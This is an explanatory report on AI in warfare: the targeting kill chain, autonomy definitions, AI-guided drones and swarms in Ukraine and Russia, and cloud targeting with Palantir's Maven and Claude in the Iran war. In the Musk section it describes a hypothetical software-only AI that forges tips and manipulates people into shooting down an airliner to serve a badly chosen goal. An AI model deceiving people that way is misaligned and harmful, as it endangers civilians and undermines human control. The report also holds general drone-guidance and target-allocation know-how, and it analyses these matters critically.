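# Autonomous weapons, AI drone warfare and the risks of superintelligence without robot bodies

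## What autonomous weapons are, and what AI without a robot body means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some of the newest are drones, aircraft with no pilot on board, and a few of these have already killed soldiers in Ukraine, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Armed forces also use AI in data centres to sort intelligence and propose targets to commanders. Another worry is that a capable enough AI with no weapons could do harm on the scale of a war by working through computer networks and the people who use them.

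### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of an attack. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It grew out of an October 1996 speech by Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that within decades it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

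In a hypothetical case, a truck that has just fired rockets from a wood is driving along a back road when a camera on a high-flying drone picks up a vehicle. This is the "find" step, and nobody knows yet what the vehicle is. Software helps here mainly because there is too much imagery for people to look at. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. An image-recognition program can process every frame. Commanders decide beforehand what the sensors should search for, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* advises anticipating results and not asking for unfocused detection.

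To "fix" the truck, staff use more sensors to establish that it is an enemy launcher and to locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. Software can compare its shape with stored examples and combine the image with other data, such as intercepted radio signals, and an analyst may confirm the match. A mistake here can carry through to the strike even if every later step is done correctly. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians, apparently because of faulty historical data. The commentary holds people responsible for that error but says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike.

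Next, a person or software has to track the truck. If the sensors lose it under trees, the staff must fix its position again and may have to find it again. Software can track an object from frame to frame while a person only watches.

The decision to attack falls in the step that Americans call "target". The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) placed approval at this step in its joint targeting manual. Staff first check the launcher against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. They also consult the list of places that nobody may strike, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and choose a weapon. These requirements can make this the slowest part of the chain, and it is also where new software could save the most time. RUSI lists tools that match weapons to targets, compare plans and estimate collateral damage.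 The person may be left only with approving the attack, and the value of that approval depends on how much time they have and whether they can see the basis for the estimates. Drawing on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

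To "engage" is to send the order and carry it out, with a last check that the target is hostile. A pilot might fire a missile. A small drone with terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last stretch of flight, can finish its dive even if the radio link drops. Finally, the staff "assess" the result by looking for a burning truck or an empty road. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, and a commander may order a second strike after a confirmed miss.

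A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may perform every step of this chain, with a much shorter approval process. Commanders can also give an aircrew the authority to attack, along with criteria that the crew must see met before it releases a weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the commander delegates more. The commander approves the criteria and perhaps an area, and software applies them to a target that no person has looked at. The Pentagon was working towards this a decade ago. *What if* (2015), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes its CODE programme, which aimed to develop teams of aircraft that would carry out all six steps when jamming had cut them off from any human commander.

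### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if they supervise and can stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or a dead radio, because a weapon that needs approval will then not attack.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop (2023) printed in full, includes weapons whose operator can override them, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, noted that the Pentagon had kept its 2012 definition almost unchanged, dropping only the word "human" before "operator".

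American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

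The categories are hard to apply to real machines. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area and then dive into a target. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the human in the loop. The same aircraft can fit either category depending on its settings and orders, so an inspector who took one apart might learn little about how its owner meant to use it.

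Just Security also gives a case where the definition is hard to apply even when everyone follows orders. A brigade sends a swarm, a group of drones that share information and divide up tasks, against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The question is whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. An operator selected the formation, but nobody selected the individual tanks. If one of these targets turns out to be something else, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the mission is responsible.

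### Where the intelligence sits

So far the talk has been of weapons, but the AI involved in a strike may be somewhere else entirely.

AI can run on a chip inside the weapon, so jamming the radio no longer stops the attack. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, can use onboard AI to choose and attack targets without contact with an operator.

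AI without a robot body can run in a data centre that directs weapons, or helps people direct them. The American military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, runs on Amazon's commercial cloud and combines many sources of intelligence on one screen. During the 2026 war in Iran it reportedly used Claude, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that American forces had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people formally make the decisions. But a definition based only on the weapon will miss most of what AI contributed to those strikes. It may miss more as militaries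 adopt AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Just Security found it unclear where an agent that plans an operation would fall under the Pentagon's categories.

An AI may also control no weapons and advise nobody who does. Such software-only AI still depends on chips, buildings and electricity, but it can't physically act on the world itself. Its output has an effect only when a connected machine or a person acts on it. An AI agent with an email account is one example. A superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be another if its makers gave it no robots.

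### Musk's network and Russell's swarm

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI probably the biggest existential threat as early as 2014, according to The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017). On 15 July 2017, he warned American state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, about AI that exists only as software. He said people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street, but he described "deep intelligence in the network" as "most dangerous", GeekWire reported. He said it could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) also described this as a bigger concern for Musk than job losses.

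Musk gave the example of an AI with the goal of raising the value of a portfolio full of defence stocks. It routes a passenger jet over a war zone, then sends the fighters on the ground an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. He was thinking of the Malaysia Airlines jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014, but stressed that he did not believe this was what had happened then. In his example, people own and fire the missile. They follow their own kill chain, and the AI only corrupts the step where they identify the target. The AI acts on a badly chosen goal from its owner, not out of hatred.

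Musk's argument is weak because it requires the AI to be able to redirect an airliner, the missile crew to trust a stranger's tip, and one disaster to grow into a war, which the real disaster in 2014 did not do by itself. He described a possibility without estimating how likely it was. His example still answers the objection that a program without a body can't kill anybody.

At the time, Russell was campaigning against a much more tangible danger, autonomous weapons. He saw nothing mysterious in their autonomy. His 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compared it to a chess program's: people write the program and press start, and it then picks the moves, in positions its programmers never saw. He thought deliberate mass killing was a larger danger than accidental civilian deaths, the usual objection to such weapons. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person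 at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and a small group could release them all at once because no one has to supervise each one. He called the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". They would be selective because the attacker could program a swarm to kill, for example, every male in a city aged 12 to 60.

The individual drones do not need to be very reliable. Russell suggested that a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate for an army, which can send three if failure is a concern. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Fog or a jammer might well defeat all three together, so the true figure could be much higher. Russell called the million-drone container speculative, and in 2015 he had conceded that smaller drones have less range and endurance,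 so larger vehicles would have to carry them to the fight.

Russell said that a conscious, malicious Skynet, the network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "has never been a real problem". Musk's hypothetical AI was neither conscious nor malicious, though, so the two men disagreed less than it might seem. The dangers they described have different requirements. An attack of the kind Russell feared requires factories and somebody willing to give the order, even if the AI in each drone is quite limited. Musk's AI could do without a factory, but it would have to be good enough at deception, or at breaking into other people's systems, to make up for having no force of its own.

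Weapons that fire by themselves are much older than the debate over autonomous weapons, with land mines the crudest example. A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but barred them from selecting humans as targets. In February 2013, Human Rights Watch asked Russell to support a new campaign to ban "killer robots", and in 2014 the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first discussed the subject. An open letter calling for a ban followed in July 2015; 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that funded the production, showed CCW diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny quadcopters massacre politicians and students. The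 Russian ambassador objected that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Castellanos-Jankiewicz dates the first probable killings by fully autonomous drones to about seven years after the screening.

Whether Musk or Russell judged the danger better depends on facts that have changed a good deal since 2017. How well do drones find and hit targets when nobody is steering, and how good are the targets proposed by software in a data centre? What happens to that software if an enemy cuts the cables or bombs the building? How much damage have hackers and forgers done with AI, and could an AI with no robots overpower people who have armies? Governments and armed groups will own most of these systems, so it also matters which of them gain from AI, whether faster decisions could start a war nobody wanted, and whether nuclear deterrence would still work if one country pulled far ahead.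 If governments agreed to limit any of this, how would they check that the others were complying?

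## How AI guides drones, alone and in swarms

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by hand over a radio link. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in September 2026 that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A device that cuts the radio link therefore defends against many of the enemy's attacks, and both armies have worked hard to build one.

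### Why jamming led to onboard AI

A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the frequencies a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands or the signals from navigation satellites. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers for her March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and bigger ones that cover much larger areas. A drone headed for targets deep inside Russia has to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupt Ukraine's own drones.

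Radio control has other weaknesses. Hills and buildings block the signal, and delays can reach two or three seconds. A truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Pilots also have to stay fairly close to the front, where Russia's Rubicon drone unit hunts them.

Operators can keep steering a drone despite jamming by using a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it, but the cable's weight reduces the drone's range and payload. Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). Onboard AI can steer the drone without a link to the operator, at least for the last part of the flight, and a small computer weighs much less than kilometres of cable.

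In 2024, Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team until early 2025, came home disillusioned and complained about jamming in particular. AI guidance has since spread and largely solved that problem, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Axe writes that it reached FPVs at scale in 2025 and, in 2026, the winged drones that hunt supply convoys up to about 240 km from the front.

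Russia has done the same with the Molniya, a crude winged drone made of foam and plywood that began as a garage project. Every mass-produced version now has basic AI guidance, according to Bondar's April 2026 CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025.

### Navigating by camera

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can work out its position from its camera. One method, visual odometry, measures how far features on the ground shift from one frame to the next and adds up the movements. The errors also accumulate, so if the estimate is off by 1% of the distance flown, the drone will be 400 metres from where it should be after 40 km. Software can correct this drift by matching the camera's view with satellite images loaded before take-off. Ukraine's long-range drones use this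 matching on routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners lay out to avoid Russian air defences.

The ground must have enough visible features for the drone to follow. Drones from the American company Skydio could at first navigate this way only below 30 metres, because their cameras picked up too few features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres. Matching also depends on the ground looking roughly as it did in the stored image, so snow can cause errors in a system trained on summer landscapes.

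A drone that can navigate by itself may still need a pilot at the end of its flight. The Ukrainian Lyutyi reportedly accounted for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. In early 2025 it could fly parts of the route by itself, but a person still did most of the steering on the final approach.

### Recognising a target and holding on to it

A neural network, a program that learns its own rules from many labelled pictures, detects objects in the drone's video. In each frame, it draws boxes around possible objects and gives each one a label, such as "truck", and a score for how well the object fits that label. The designers set a threshold, and the drone reacts only to scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also raises more false alarms.

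The Ukrainian developers in Bondar's study train small models on small datasets, because a cheap chip can run them and engineers can retrain them quickly. Average detection range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km by early 2025, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. Detection gets harder with distance because the target covers fewer pixels. In the image from a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a tank 7 metres long spans about 26 pixels at 300 metres and only 8 at 1 km. In *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026), a Ukrainian programmer who goes by "Jack" says that reliability drops quickly once a target is a few pixels in size. Better cameras help, but good ones, especially thermal cameras, are expensive to put in a drone that flies once.

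Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade a drone's camera image, and city streets fill it with clutter. Both armies also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so they would no longer match the images in a drone's memory. Bondar reports that AI can pick out decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. That may be true of some systems, but an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks still regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots had spotted.

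Much of the AI in use leaves target recognition to the pilot. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module, priced at $50 to $100 in early 2025, with a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies towards a target, such as a truck, finds it on the screen and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the software takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline as it moves. The pilot can lock on from well outside a 300-metre jamming zone, so losing the signal inside it no longer matters much.

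The Molniya's version is simpler. Its software follows an object that moves and stands out from the background, without identifying it. This makes it cheap and robust, but if the lock slipped from a military truck to a van passing in front of it, the software would not detect the mistake.

### How often the drones hit

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, or 6.7 drones at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. A commander who wants a 95% chance of at least one hit needs 19 drones at the lower rate and 3 at the higher one. Bondar's own estimate is similar: one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. Even if the guidance module doubled the price of a drone, the average cost per hit would fall by about 60%.

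How much AI improves accuracy depends a good deal on the skill of the pilots it is compared with. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, starts from the skilled range and says AI raises accuracy to around 80%. An increase from 40% to 80% cuts the number of drones needed per hit from 2.5 to 1.3, which is useful but not revolutionary. AI therefore helps mediocre pilots most, and a long war needs many of them. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to about a day.

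The definition of a hit is also fairly generous. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin. The percentages also come from interviews, some with people who sell the equipment, rather than controlled trials. One manufacturer told CSIS in early 2025 that its system could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, an article about the race to be ready by 2027, states in a subheading that AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". By the summer of 2026 Axe was describing relentless AI-guided attacks on supply convoys, so at least some of the drones can now hit moving trucks.

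Newer figures measure different things. A caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) gives interceptor drones, which ram other drones in the air, success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. The outlet has links to the Ukrainian state, and "as high as" describes the best case. An aircraft against an open sky is also likely to be easier to detect than a truck under trees. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that video analysis software in a command system, not on a drone, detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware in about 2.2 seconds. He counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, wants standard benchmarks for comparing such systems, like those for language models. Until these exist, the 70–80% figure is best read as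 what satisfied users report.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hit rates describe what happens after somebody has picked the right target. When software picks the target, its usefulness depends heavily on what share of the objects in view are military.

Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The detector flags 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That makes 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 32% of the alarms are right. If the drone attacked everything it flagged, about two out of three objects it hit would be civilian.

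On a stretch of front that civilians have left, perhaps half of all vehicles are military, and about 98% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Designers would learn very little from a test there about how the detector would perform in a city. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of correct alarms in the first example to 83%, but the detector would usually then miss more real targets.

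Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. He showed images of Russian combat vehicles with a percentage above each one. In a busy town, the share of objects scoring 80% that are Russian vehicles may not be four in five, because it depends on how many tractors, delivery vans and other objects get the same score.

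### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers and investigators say that no pilot was guiding it (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). They say Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software was supposed to find an exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

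The investigators base this on several pieces of evidence. The Molniyas they examined in the city had cameras but no antennas. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on them was unencrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images used for navigation and read the code, which they say revealed the types of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

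The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio. They do not show that AI selected the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna. The computer and the terrain images do not show it either, since a drone that navigates by camera to a preset point would carry both. The claim about target selection therefore rests on the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed modules inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but this verifies only the hardware, not the code.

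It is also unclear how much the investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet's summary of the newspaper's article, notes that the article does not show that drone's wreckage. Kramer describes the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack" as unencrypted, whereas Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says the data came from drones that did not explode. If the Norwegian version is right, the investigators inferred the fatal drone's behaviour from the other drones. That is reasonable for drones of one type attacking one city, but it can't establish what the fatal drone's software had locked on to in the last seconds, if anything.

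Even if every detail of the Ukrainian account is correct, people chose the petrol station, a civilian site, and the AI only had to pick a spot within it. The AI did not choose to kill these three people. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached its intended target, so the immediate cause of the deaths may have been poor obstacle avoidance. A human pilot might have avoided the building and hit the propane, which could have been worse. The case is weak evidence that AI misidentifies civilians. It is stronger evidence that Russia is willing to test unpiloted weapons in an inhabited city, where Ukraine says the tests began in May.

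Bondar told Kramer it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) broadened this to the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop, which would include soldiers. That claim is doubtful, because Bondar's April study had already concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

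### How far autonomy has got

The drone in that study is the V2U. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had sensors, a Jetson Orin computer and, reportedly, a freely available object detector called YOLOv5, but no modem or other means of communication. Since no operator could contact them in flight, either someone chose their targets before launch or their software selected the targets on the way. Bondar believes the software selected them, partly because of an incident in May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route when they came upon a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and attacked.

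An operator could have redirected the group, since V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, after the attack, still had mobile-network modems. It is hard to tell from a drone's behaviour whether a person or software is controlling it. For example, ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, apparently with AI steering at the end. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's.

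The evidence for Ukraine's own first case is thinner. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to any operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. People then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. If that count is complete, the ten drones made at most three hits. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed". Fedorov has said that Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, with no deaths reported so far.

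In the same month that Bondar concluded Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, Euromaidan Press reported, after more than a dozen interviews, that no such weapon existed. The two claims are partly compatible. "Jack" meant systems that search, identify, decide and attack reliably and in large numbers. A few V2Us or one test near Bakhmut do not meet that standard, but the weapons involved still count as autonomous, because the definition does not depend on how well they work.

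Recent Russian models go beyond the lock-on of the early Molniya. The Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says that new "Seeker" versions of the Molniya and the larger Geran combine onboard target recognition with terminal guidance, and that Russia already uses them extensively. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) said in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands operating at once were plausible within a few years. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has cautioned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

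### Swarms

Drones flying together are a swarm only if they coordinate with one another. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines remotely.

One common way to divide targets is an auction. Each drone's computer works out a figure for each target, such as the distance to it or the battery charge needed to attack it, and broadcasts that figure as a bid. The lowest bid wins. For example, drone A might be 2 km from a truck and 3 km from a gun, while drone B is 3 km from the truck and 9 km from the gun. If the group settles the lowest bid first, A gets the truck and B has to fly 9 km to the gun, for a total of 11 km. Swapping the targets would cut the total to 6 km. Auctions of this kind are quick and need little data, but they don't always find the best plan.

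If one drone runs the auction, the enemy can stop it by shooting that drone down. Consensus methods avoid this by having every drone keep its own table of the best bid so far for each target and repeatedly send it to whichever drones are in range. When a drone receives a better bid than its own, it gives up that target and bids on another. After enough exchanges, all the tables agree. In a line of five drones that can each reach only their neighbours, a bid from one end takes four exchanges to reach the other. If jamming splits the group, each part will agree on its own plan, and two drones may dive at the same truck, which wastes a drone but doesn't stop the attack.

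How many drones one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do. A Ukrainian drone developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. Suppose each drone needs approval once every five minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds. One operator working without pause can then handle at most ten drones. If the drones reach the target area together, all ten requests arrive at once, and the operator doesn't get to the last one for four and a half minutes. With the detector from the earlier example, about seven of the ten requests would be for something that isn't military. An operator who only sets the mission and watches for trouble could nominally supervise hundreds of drones, but would have little chance of stopping a particular mistake.

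There is little evidence of swarms in combat. CSIS found only small-scale experiments on the Ukrainian side in early 2025. The Russian company Kronshtadt had been promoting swarms since 2021, including an unmanned jet that would direct up to ten small drones, but Bondar found no sign that it ever fielded them. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, credits Ukraine with combining autonomy and swarming to retake territory, but the film's summary gives no numbers and doesn't explain how the drones coordinate.

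The V2U comes closest. Six or seven fly in a staggered formation, and when air defences bring one down, the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup, apparently without radio. Bondar suggests that the cameras recognise markings painted on the other drones' wings, but says she is inferring this from images. If she is right, each drone reacts to the neighbours it can see, like a bird in a flock, rather than bidding for tasks as in an auction. That is enough to keep a formation together, but dividing up a list of targets would be much harder without exchanging data. The six silent drones over Zaporizhzhia may not have been coordinating at all.

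The United States and China are spending billions of dollars on autonomous weapons, but neither can test them under the conditions that Ukraine and Russia face every day. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions AI drones in a Chinese military parade and an American plan to field thousands of cheap drones. A parade doesn't show how well a drone withstands jamming, and American drones have had mixed results in Ukraine. Skydio designed its X2 drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were based on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemy jamming was minimal. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the X2's radio link, and Skydio's reputation with the troops suffered. Its staff made more than 30 trips to the country between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone that can resist jamming and navigate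 without GPS.

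## How cloud software finds targets and plans strikes

Drones in Ukraine carry AI on board because jamming cuts them off from their operators. A headquarters with a good connection can instead run its software in a data centre and draw on far more sensors and computing power than a drone could carry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven, the best-known decision-support system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets, and one of the buildings they hit was a girls' school.

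### From sensor feed to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the backlog with a 2022 estimate by Maxar's chief technology officer that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from the company's satellites alone.

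Maven first gathers data from sources such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through Maven, and it has added many since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On a 12-hour shift, 3% is about 22 minutes.

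Image-recognition models then label the objects in the pictures. They work much like the detectors on drones, but they can be larger because they run in a data centre. The software draws a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen, and a person can confirm or correct the label.

The software also fuses the feeds by working out which reports concern the same object and putting them on one map. This can remove many false alarms. The drone detector in the earlier example raised 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so 32% of its alarms were right. Suppose an antenna also picks up military radio traffic from half of the military objects but only 5% of the others. If staff keep only the alarms that come with radio traffic, about 48 correct and 10 false ones remain, so 83% are right, but half the real targets are lost. The calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes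 independently. If both reports come from the same old database entry, the second adds no evidence.

Next, the software ranks the possible targets. A rocket launcher about to fire would normally rank above an empty warehouse, but the Pentagon has not published the weights Maven uses. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could make the attack. The user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, pick one, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

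In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. However, this compares exercises with a real war, and CSIS gives no error rate for either team.

### What a language model adds

Maven worked for years without a language model. The main one it has used is Anthropic's Claude, available through a Palantir product that also lets users build their own AI assistants. Analysts can ask questions in ordinary English, such as which launchers have moved since Tuesday, and get answers drawn from reports and detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses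 of action. An anonymous official at the same agency said language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran war differ. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that CENTCOM used it through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be true if Claude points to a site and a person or another program then enters it as a target. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that American forces reportedly used the model even though President Trump had just told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

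A language model can also state a falsehood fluently. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and the benchmark tested what they could recall unaided, whereas Maven gives its model documents to work from, so the figures are weak evidence of Claude's error rate in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that a well-written recommendation with precise coordinates looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, which is true even for a much better model.

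In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a further step, a network of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War, says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That keeps a person in the loop but shifts some of the choosing to software. An analyst who questions Maven decides what to ask about, whereas agents that search unprompted narrow thousands of developments to the few the commander will hear about.

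Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, that a language model must fail at some tasks because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, or small chunk of text. This limit matters less for an agent, which can take more steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. The article also reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official, who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, conceded that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

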